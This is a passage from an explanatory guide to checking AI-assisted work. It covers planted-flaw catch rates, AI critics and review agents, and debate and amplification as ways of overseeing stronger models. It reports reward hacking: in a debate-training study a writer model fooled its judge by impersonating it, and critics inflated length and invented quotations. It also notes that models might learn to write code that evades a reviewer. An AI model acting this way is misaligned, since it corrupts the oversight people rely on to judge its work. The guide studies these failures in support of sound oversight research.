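About six real flaws therefore remain undiscovered. But twenty planted flaws are a small sample, and a reviewer with a somewhat higher or lower true rate could easily have found 12 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 39% to 78%. This makes a large difference to the estimate:

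| Catch rate | Real flaws in all | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | About 12 | About 3 |
| 60% | 15 | 6 |
| 39% | About 23 | About 14 |

Even this range is too narrow, because it ignores the role of chance in finding the nine real flaws. A reviewer who catches exactly 60% on average could easily find nine flaws when there are 12 in all, or when there are 19. Planting more flaws would reduce the uncertainty about the catch rate. If the reviewer found 60 out of 100 planted flaws, the interval for the catch rate would shrink to 50–69%, and the estimated total would be between 13 and 18. The company could plant that many over several months.

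The calculation is least helpful when the reviewer finds nothing. Zero divided by any catch rate is zero, so the estimate is zero flaws. Yet a reviewer with a 60% catch rate would miss a single serious flaw 40% of the time. For a login system, where one flaw can let an attacker in, the catch rate is more useful than the estimated total.

The company should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to every line would catch every flaw but wouldn't help separate flaws from sound work. It should calculate separate rates for different kinds of flaw, too. Suppose the reviewer found all ten planted mistakes in ordinary behaviour but only two of ten planted security flaws. The overall rate is still 60%. If eight of the nine real flaws the reviewer found concerned ordinary behaviour and one concerned security, the estimate becomes 8 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 0.2 = 13 flaws. That leaves four undiscovered,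 fewer than before, but all four are security flaws. With samples this small, the figures are only a rough guide to where the reviewer needs help.

The same method works outside software. A colleague could plant a wrong total in a market analysis, or a citation to a report that contradicts the claim it is cited for.

### Why real flaws may be harder to find

The calculation assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, but planted ones are probably easier, partly because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about. If nobody at the company has heard of email scanners that use up login links, nobody will plant a flaw that involves them, and the reviewer's blind spot won't affect the score.

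Real flaws that reach the reviewer have also survived checks by the change's author and the automatic tests, which remove many of the obvious mistakes. A flaw planted afterwards hasn't been through these checks, so the company should run the usual tests on the altered copies and discard any planted flaw that the tests catch.

A planted flaw may also be inconsistent with the material around it. Someone who changes a link's lifetime from fifteen minutes to fifteen hours may forget to update the comment above it, which still gives the right figure. An AI that had misunderstood the request would probably have written the same wrong figure in the code, the comment and the explanation. In Zietsman's experiments, comments stating the relevant convention gave an AI reviewer much the same kind of unintended help. Finally, reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

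These differences can change the result considerably. If the reviewer catches 60% of planted flaws but only 30% of real ones, the nine real flaws found imply 30 in all. That leaves 21 undiscovered, instead of the six estimated from the 60% rate.

A company can get harder test cases by reinserting real flaws that an earlier review missed and that were found later, then giving them to reviewers who haven't seen them. Because these flaws were missed once, they may be harder to catch than the average flaw and make the catch rate look too low. A company that measures the catch rate on both these and easier test cases might reasonably expect the true rate to lie between the two. But the harder set still excludes flaws that nobody has discovered, and the catch rate on those could be even lower.

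## Using AI critics and review agents

A reviewer who catches 60% of planted flaws can try to catch more by having an AI system read the same work. An AI critic is a model that comments on possible flaws in a piece of work, and a review agent is an AI critic for code changes.

A critic makes the reviewer's task easier, because confirming a reported flaw usually takes much less effort than searching for one. If the agent reports that one line of the login system copies tokens into a statistics file, an engineer can check that line in a minute or two. This helps when there is too much work to review, but when the work is beyond the reviewer's competence, it helps only if they can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out.

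### How developers train a critic

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI reported an early test of the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to criticise summaries by having it imitate critiques that people had written of its own summaries. Other people then looked for flaws in summaries of longer passages, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Those with the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

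To check whether people with help were simply accepting bad critiques, the researchers asked some writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and still only 45% with it. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

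Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models detect that an answer is flawed with how well they write critiques identifying the flaw. They found no clear sign that critique writing caught up with detection as models grew. A model may therefore detect that something is wrong without giving the reviewer a usable comment.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. They trained a critic called CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, mostly on programs with known bugs:

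1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and records what it is. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The critic being trained writes several critiques of the altered program.
3. The contractor rates the critiques, knowing which of them found the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings and guides the critic's training in the usual way.

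Inserting a known bug into code helps reviewers judge critiques they can't fully check. With ordinary code, contractors might be unable to verify an obscure comment in a critique or notice what the critique had missed. When they knew about one serious bug, they could at least tell whether the critique had found it. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse in automatic evaluations.

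CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes reviewing each program. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they didn't know particular libraries well. They expect some people could have beaten CriticGPT. The programs were short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files.

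### Flaws caught and false alarms

An AI critic can catch more bugs by flagging more possible problems. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs. They built a search procedure that generates 28 critiques and chooses the one with the highest reward score after adding a bonus for each passage it criticises. Raising the bonus produces critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more nonexistent ones.

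Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques about as comprehensive as the model's own. They included fewer invented problems than the model did, but more than people working alone. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering its output.

How many false alarms to accept depends on what a missed flaw would cost. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, describes a comment as worthwhile if the harm it could prevent outweighs the cost of checking it and the harm a wrong claim could do. If *p* is the probability that the comment is right, one way to write this is:

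*p × harm prevented > cost of checking + (1 − p) × harm from a wrong claim*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a comment takes five minutes to check and a wrong one leads to an hour of needless rework. If the comment reports a bug that would waste ten hours of the company's time, it is worth making when 600*p* > 5 + 60(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that it is right. That requires a chance of about 10%. If it reports a confusing name that would waste ten minutes of someone's time, it needs a chance of about 93%. A critic of the login system should therefore report even doubtful security flaws but leave out most doubts about style.

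AI reviewers can also raise false alarms when they compare code with a written requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models frequently rejected correct code. They misjudged more solutions when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and correct the code, although people often expect such requests to make a model more careful. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have encouraged that answer.

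The models could not run the code, and some were older, such as GPT-4o, so current agents may do better. Still, if an agent objects that the login system violates an acceptance criterion, the manager should check the objection before asking for changes, because replacing correct code to satisfy a mistaken objection could introduce a flaw.

### How a review agent examines a change

CriticGPT received only a question and an answer, whereas a review agent typically receives the whole repository, the proposed change and its description. It lists the changed lines, looks at their history, opens related files and searches for other places that use the same code. It may run a test before writing its comments in order of severity.

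In the login example, the changed lines might show only that the server builds each link from a stored address. An agent can trace that address and find that the server copies it from the visitor's request, which lets an attacker redirect the link. A critic that sees only the changed lines can't establish this. Trębacz reports that access to the full repository is very important to how well OpenAI's reviewer performs.

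In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded the steps of review agents using ten different models. Opening and searching files accounted for 75% of the steps, while running code accounted for only 8%. The number of steps per review also varied by model. Half of the reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had ended by the 17th step, compared with the 35th for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

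### CRBugBench

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench to measure how many known bugs review agents catch. It uses bugs that people confirmed and fixed. Many earlier benchmarks treated human review comments as the right answers, which penalises an agent for valid comments that no human made. Of CRBugBench's 1,800 tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large repositories belonging to one company.

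In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and in the rest, people discovered it afterwards. To find which change had introduced a bug discovered after merging, the researchers took the lines that the later fix deleted or modified and used the version history to see which change had last touched them. This can identify the wrong change, for example if it had only reorganised those lines, so an AI model checked each match. The researchers inspected 40 of the resulting bugs themselves and judged 37 to be genuine and detectable from the available context.

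For each task, the agent received the repository as it stood before the change, with all later history removed. Nobody told it that the change contained a bug. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether any comment identified the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 40 reviews.

The main measure was the share of bugs that appeared among an agent's first five comments. Averaging the results for the two kinds of open-source task gives:

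| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging | All, within five comments | All, first comment only | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 |

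The best catch rate rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. Much of this gain came with longer lists of comments. When only the first comment is counted, the rate rose from 36% to 42%. Opus 5 wrote nearly three times as many comments as Opus 4.6, and a reviewer has to check them. The benchmark doesn't measure how much of that checking is wasted, because it records whether an agent found the known bug but not whether its other comments were correct.

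A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 and took just under ten minutes on average, so a company could afford one for every change. But results on open-source code may not predict performance on a company's own code well. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the two company repositories. That figure is apparently in percentage points, like the paper's other differences, so a fall that large would reduce a catch rate of 72% to about 46%.

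One reason is that only 22.8% of the company's bugs could be found from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. This difference explains about a fifth of the gap. The models' training data may also have included the public projects, and perhaps later discussions of the bugs, but could not have included the company's code. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed. A company should therefore test an agent on its own past bugs before relying on any published figure.

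A more basic limit is that the answer key contains only bugs that people eventually found, so the benchmark can't measure how well agents catch flaws beyond human detection. An agent would get the same score whether it reported or missed a real flaw that nobody had ever noticed. The results give some reason for caution, since every model in the table caught fewer of the bugs that human reviewers had missed than of the bugs reviewers had caught. If that pattern continues, agents will miss still more of the flaws that people have never found.

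### The bugs that agents miss

Agents had more trouble with changes that were large, mixed several kinds of file, or were meant to fix another bug. They were also worse at catching usability problems and less severe bugs. After allowing for other differences, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the changed lines revealed it as when finding it required knowledge of other files or a trial run. An agent that caught 80% of the first kind would be expected to catch about 60% of similar bugs of the second kind.

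Most of the bugs that agents missed were in files they had opened. The six leading models inspected the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some errors came from believing the author's claims about the code. In one task, a code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, and every model endorsed the code even though it didn't implement that behaviour. In another, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A review agent should therefore also receive the human's acceptance criteria, which don't depend on the author's claims.

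Human reviewers and agents tend to miss different problems. According to Yang and colleagues, human reviewers were relatively better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain and relatively worse at catching severe bugs. The difference was much wider with an earlier model. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but found only 10% of the issues that people had raised. The two results are compatible because this study covered quality issues of every kind, whereas CRBugBench covers only bugs and much newer models.

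### When people see the AI's review first

A review agent's high catch rate doesn't guarantee that the person using it will write a better review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in twelve small programs, and the developers wrote 72 reviews. They wrote a third of these from scratch, a third starting from a GPT-4 review, and a third starting from a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted issue but presented as the work of an AI.

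Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it reported. They submitted an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 for those who worked alone, but the additional issues were minor. The planted issues were generally more serious, and the median review found half of them with or without GPT-4. Developers with an AI review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found few planted issues beyond those it had reported.

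The AI reviews saved no measurable time either, even when they were complete, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This fits the survey finding that people who used AI to review reported no less difficulty keeping up. With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest saving. GPT-4 also missed more than half of the planted issues, so a current agent would provide a better starting point. But a better agent wouldn't necessarily stop people from neglecting the lines it doesn't mention.

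Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. The developers then search for problems independently, but the AI can't shorten their search. A team could use this order for high-risk changes and show the AI's comments first for the rest.

OpenAI has reported a more favourable experience with its own tool. Trębacz said in November 2025 that the company's model reviewed every pull request in its internal repositories and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The company was reporting on its own product and gave no comparison group. Reactions can indicate whether developers found the model's comments useful, but not whether the model missed problems. Trębacz also reported that people were starting to treat the model's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy.

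### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Suppose a human misses 40% of flaws and an agent misses 28%. If their errors are independent, the agent misses 28% of the flaws that the human missed, so together they miss about 11% of all flaws (0.40 × 0.28). If their errors overlap fully, the human misses every flaw that the agent misses, so together they still miss 28% and the human's search adds nothing to the agent's.

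The two main studies allow a comparison with these extremes:

| Case | Human alone misses | AI alone misses | Both miss if errors are independent | Both miss if errors overlap fully | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 28% | 11% | 28% | |
| CRBugBench, findings combined afterwards | 50% | 28% | 14% | 28% | 18% |
| Developers who saw GPT-4's review first | 50% | 58% | 29% | 50% | 50% |

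By design, CRBugBench has equal numbers of open-source bugs that human reviewers caught before merging and bugs that they missed. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, a somewhat lower rate than for the bugs people caught. Together, people and Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of all these bugs, assuming that people would have searched just as hard with the agent's comments in front of them and would have accepted every correct one.

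The developers in the experiment did worse than they would have if their errors and the AI's were independent. The combined result looks as if their errors overlapped completely, although the comparison is rough because the figure for GPT-4 is an average and the others are medians. The developers and the AI may have started with different blind spots, but once the developers had seen the AI's review, they largely stopped looking elsewhere.

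Two AI systems can share blind spots too, but simply counting how often they agree would exaggerate the problem. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree about whether to get an answer right 82% of the time even if their errors are independent, since both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. Researchers therefore measure the agreement beyond chance:

*error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

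Error consistency is 0 if the systems' errors are independent and 1 if the systems succeed and fail on exactly the same items. For people and Opus 5 on CRBugBench, the observed agreement is about 58% and the expected agreement is 50%, so the error consistency is about 0.15.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to take the models' confidence into account. They applied it to 130 language models answering multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, a second opinion from another company's model will become less useful as people come to depend on it more.

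They also tested nine models as judges of other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. This suggests that a review agent may be too lenient towards code from a similar model. But the models are now old, the questions had little to do with code, and the study doesn't establish what caused the correlation.

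On CRBugBench, a single code review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs. When another agent combined three reviews by that model, the rate rose to 60.8%. Combining reviews from three different models gave 59.8%, so variety brought no extra benefit. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol once for a more comprehensive review worked better than either, catching 62.7% at much lower cost. The lack of benefit from variety is weak evidence that the models share blind spots, because the combining agent may have discarded correct comments. In Zietsman's small experiments, four AI systems all missed one planted bug, but Gemini consistently caught another that Claude always missed.

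A company can measure how much the errors of its human reviewer and its agent overlap by giving each the same planted flaws separately and counting how many both miss. Suppose the human misses 12 of 20 flaws and the agent misses 8. If their errors were independent, they would have about five misses in common. If they have eight in common, the company should look for a different kind of check instead of adding another similar agent.

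### When to trust a critic's silence

A reviewer can check an agent's comment but has nothing to check when the agent makes none. How much the lack of a comment should reassure the reviewer depends on how often the agent catches the kind of flaw in question. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a serious security flaw, and the agent catches 72% of these flaws and raises no false alarms. It will comment on about 14 changes and pass over the other 86, of which about six are flawed. A change with no comment therefore has about a 7% chance of containing such a flaw, down from 20%. If the agent catches only a fifth of these flaws, the chance is still about 17%.

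An AI reviewer's silence is most trustworthy when the company has measured a high catch rate on similar flaws in its own code, the change is small, and the changed lines contain everything needed to judge it. Even then, 7% may be acceptable for a change to a page's wording but not for a change to a login system. Yang and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports merging without human supervision only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

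The reviewer should also know what the agent was asked to report. The standard prompt in CRBugBench told agents to include only important findings, and GPT-5.6 Sol left out bugs that it reported when given a more comprehensive prompt. An agent that reports nothing may therefore have found signs of a problem that were too weak to include. The manager can ask narrower questions, such as where the system stores or writes login tokens, and have the agent list every location it finds. The engineer can then check the list, which is more useful than a general statement that the agent found no problems.

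Changing the reviewer's model can change which bugs it misses, and therefore what a review with no objections shows about the code. In CRBugBench, some upgrades raised the overall catch rate but missed up to 8.9% of the bugs that the previous model had caught, so the company should repeat its measurements after an upgrade. Training can also make the review less effective. Trębacz notes that the same model both writes and reviews code at OpenAI, and that models could learn to write code that avoids the reviewer's objections.

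### When the human cannot judge the critique

Trębacz found that even very experienced engineers had difficulty assessing a critic's comments on code they didn't maintain. In several cases, Trębacz first thought a comment on familiar code was wrong and learned only after an hour's investigation that the model was right. The product manager has this difficulty with nearly every technical comment.

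As with the stolen database, the manager can first ask the agent for a demonstration. If the agent claims that an attacker can make login emails point to another site, it can try the attack on a test copy of the system, and the manager can check where the link in the resulting email points. Someone should also confirm that the test copy matches the real system. A failed demonstration doesn't show that the objection was wrong.

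When an AI reviewer objects that code violates a requirement, Jin and Chen propose having the AI correct the supposed fault and then running tests on both versions. If the original fails a relevant test that the corrected version passes, the objection has some support. If the original passes every test and the correction breaks something, the objection was probably mistaken. The method's reliability depends on how well the tests cover the disputed behaviour.

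Some objections can't be demonstrated quickly, such as a claim that the code will be hard to change in two years. The manager could ask another AI to assess the critique, but its agreement may mean little if both AIs make the same errors. McAleese and colleagues mention that AI might help people judge critiques, but they don't know whether this would work. Having two AI systems argue before a human judge is a more developed version of the same idea.

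Otherwise, the manager can take the objection to the engineer. Even an unresolved critique may save time, because the engineer can spend twelve minutes on one disputed decision instead of two hours on the whole system. If no engineer is available, the manager should leave the disputed part out of the product or replace it with a simpler design that avoids the question. The manager shouldn't dismiss the comment because nobody understands it, since that isn't evidence that the work is sound.

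## Breaking a hard judgement into questions a weaker judge can answer

The product manager can't judge most of a review agent's technical comments. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several methods for closing this competence gap without training the manager as an engineer. Most break a question the manager can't answer into smaller ones until the manager can answer some of them.

### Splitting the question

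The manager can't judge whether a stranger could get into a customer's account. Part of that question is whether a stranger could guess a login token, which depends on how many tokens are possible and how many guesses the server accepts before the token expires. Suppose a token is a six-digit number and the server accepts ten guesses from each computer. An attacker who controls 10,000 computers can make 100,000 guesses at a million possible tokens, so the chance of guessing a particular customer's token is one in ten. Once somebody supplies the numbers, the manager can do this calculation and see that the risk is far too high.

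Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training AI systems through this kind of splitting, which they called iterated amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version, in which the model learns by imitation:

1. A person splits a hard question into parts and puts them to a model.
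2. The person combines the model's answers into an answer to the whole question.
3. Training teaches the model to give that combined answer by itself.
4. The person uses the improved model to help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

People only have to split questions sensibly and combine the answers, so nobody has to judge a finished answer to a question far above their level. In the same year, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a related method called recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI helpers on easier tasks and then use them to evaluate work on harder ones.

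Splitting can fail in two ways that the manager would not notice. If the model reports that tokens have twelve digits when they have six, the manager will reach the wrong conclusion even with correct arithmetic. Or nobody may ask whether the server issues tokens in a predictable order. If it does, a few guesses may be enough to find a valid token, however long the tokens are. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on algorithmic problems, which are much easier to split cleanly than security questions.

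### A debate about one login decision

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using an argument between two AI systems to break a hard judgement into easier questions. The systems defend opposite answers in short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

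The manager had to leave the engineer to decide whether another company could get a working login token from the shop's login page. Suppose two debaters argue about this question. Debater A says no, because the page tells browsers not to pass its address, which contains the token, to other sites. Debater B replies that the page runs a visitor-statistics script from another company. A script can read its page's address, and the token is still unused then because the server waits for the customer to press a button. A accepts this but argues that a stolen token would be useless, since a login link works only in the browser that requested it. B answers that the server skips that check for phones, and that a thief's computer can easily pretend to be a phone.

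The manager now has to test whether a link requested on a laptop will open on a phone, which takes about two minutes. If the phone logs in, B wins. If it doesn't, B's last claim was false and A wins.

The manager never checked whether a script can read the page's address. Neither debater disputed it, and the method relies on each debater to challenge any false claim that helps the other. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may share a mistake and leave it unchallenged. If A won, that would also show only that B found no better objection, since confirming a flaw is much easier than ruling one out.

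*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with factored cognition, in which a person splits a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable amount of time. Debate also ends with a question that is easy to check, but it needs far fewer checks. If each question splits into five and the splitting goes four levels deep, there are 625 questions at the bottom. A debate follows one path through the levels, so the judge has to settle only one of those questions.

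### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy to complexity theory. A fast judge who receives a piece of evidence can settle questions in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

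A board game shows how competition between two players can help a weaker judge settle a hard question. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, each player has ten choices at every move, and there are no draws. Whether White can force a win from the opening position depends on up to 10⁴⁰ possible games. A winning strategy has to answer every reply Black could make, so White can't prove that one exists by showing a single sequence of moves. But if both players are perfect, they can settle the question by playing once, because White will win exactly when a winning strategy exists. The judge only has to check that the 40 moves were legal and see who won.

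The result therefore assumes that the debaters argue perfectly and that the judge evaluates the final state of the debate correctly. But a debater with the right answer can lose by failing to find the argument that proves it. Irving and colleagues say that whether debate works in practice depends on empirical questions about people and the tasks they give to AI. Their first experiment used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. Two agents revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to the classifier, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels shown.

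Later theory weakened the assumption about the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) describes forms of debate in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. Obfuscated arguments remain a problem. A dishonest debater might present a hundred plausible steps towards a false conclusion, and an honest opponent might know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks its claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the honest side no longer has to point to the exact flaw. The protocol is theoretical, and its guarantees depend on conditions that a dispute about software may not meet.

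### Testing a method on judges who know less

Measuring whether a method helps requires someone who knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues used a setup called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. The non-experts use the method to reach a verdict, and the experts' answers show whether that verdict is correct. In the login example, the manager would judge each decision with the AI's help, and the engineer would check the manager's verdicts.

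In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and they did better than both the assistant alone and people working without it. The assistant was not trying to deceive anyone, so this was a fairly easy test. The experiment's design, called sandwiching, also needs questions that some expert can answer, so applying its results to work beyond every expert is an extrapolation.

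The early debate experiments created a similar knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge. Most compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that Michael and colleagues assigned their adviser the correct answer half the time. It also reports that in a later experiment with language models as advisers, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

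| Experiment | Judges | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | Questions about a passage they could not see | Debate beat consultancy with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | People and weaker models | Questions about a passage they could not see | Debate helped, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate |
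| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) | Weaker models | Mathematics, code, logic and other tasks, many with nothing hidden | Smaller gains over consultancy; no consistent gain over answering directly when nothing was hidden |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the early gains therefore came from debaters finding relevant quotations, which is useful but doesn't require the judge to evaluate an argument. The manager's situation is between that of a judge who can see the passage and one who can't. They can open the login code, but a quoted line helps only if they understand it.

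### Which judges benefit

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments with 507 people and hid nothing from them. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false claim, read an argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

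| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser, whom they could question | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with groups deciding by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, a statistically significant gain, but making the judges guess afresh would have produced about half of that rise, because guessing between two claims would score 50%. The judges were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate. The results suggest that debate is better than hearing one side, but they don't support relying on one person's verdict.

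The results suggest two easy improvements, having judges vote and asking how confident they are. Voting helped, whereas group discussion of the debate added nothing. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in that analysis. A manager could therefore act on confident verdicts and take the rest to the engineer.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could have been due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of Claude copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of different models.

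Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results. They used programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

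The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two unsuccessful combinations, judges checked the solution far less often when a critic was involved, and they summarised its objections instead of checking them. They behaved like the developers who stopped searching for flaws after reading an AI's review. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but a company can test whether both conditions hold before relying on the method.

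Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in these experiments, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. When the reviewer can confirm the flaws in a piece of work, an ordinary AI critic may therefore do as well as a full debate with less computation.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judge but lowered it by about three points for two stronger ones. The comparison comes from only one pair of advisers, and the approach can fail when both advisers make the same mistake and agree on it.

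How far any of this extends to much stronger AI is uncertain. Engels and colleagues (2025) used four adversarial games to study chains of supervision, in which each system oversees a stronger one. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. Elasky and colleagues report that, at a given difference in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

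### Training a model with debate

These experiments used debate to help a judge reach a verdict, but the inventors of debate intended it for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this use at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, while a weaker model that stayed fixed during training acted as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The writer's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic received the remainder.

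Without a critic, the writer learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

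The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every exchange by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objections, and the critics rarely did so by the end of training. Against a weaker judge, critics often invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, and they don't know whether the benefits extend to tasks without definite answers.

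This was a research experiment, and Kenton and colleagues don't claim that Google trains its released models this way. Developers publish few details of how they train their products, so it is hard to know whether any of them uses debate or amplification in production. Single AI critics are in everyday use, for example in OpenAI's internal code review.

### Winning without being right

A judge may reward the more persuasive side instead of the correct one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far text conversations moved people's opinions on British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

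The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, and it was then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was nearly unrelated to whether people thought their partner, AI or human, had lied or made things up.

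This is a serious warning for anyone who judges an AI's explanation by how convincing it sounds. It is weaker evidence against debate, because the conversations had one persuader and no opponent, and were about questions of opinion with no correct answer. In a debate between two copies of the same model, both sides are equally good at persuasion. Debate fails if persuasive skill helps the false side more than the true one, or if one side uses tricks that the other doesn't answer.

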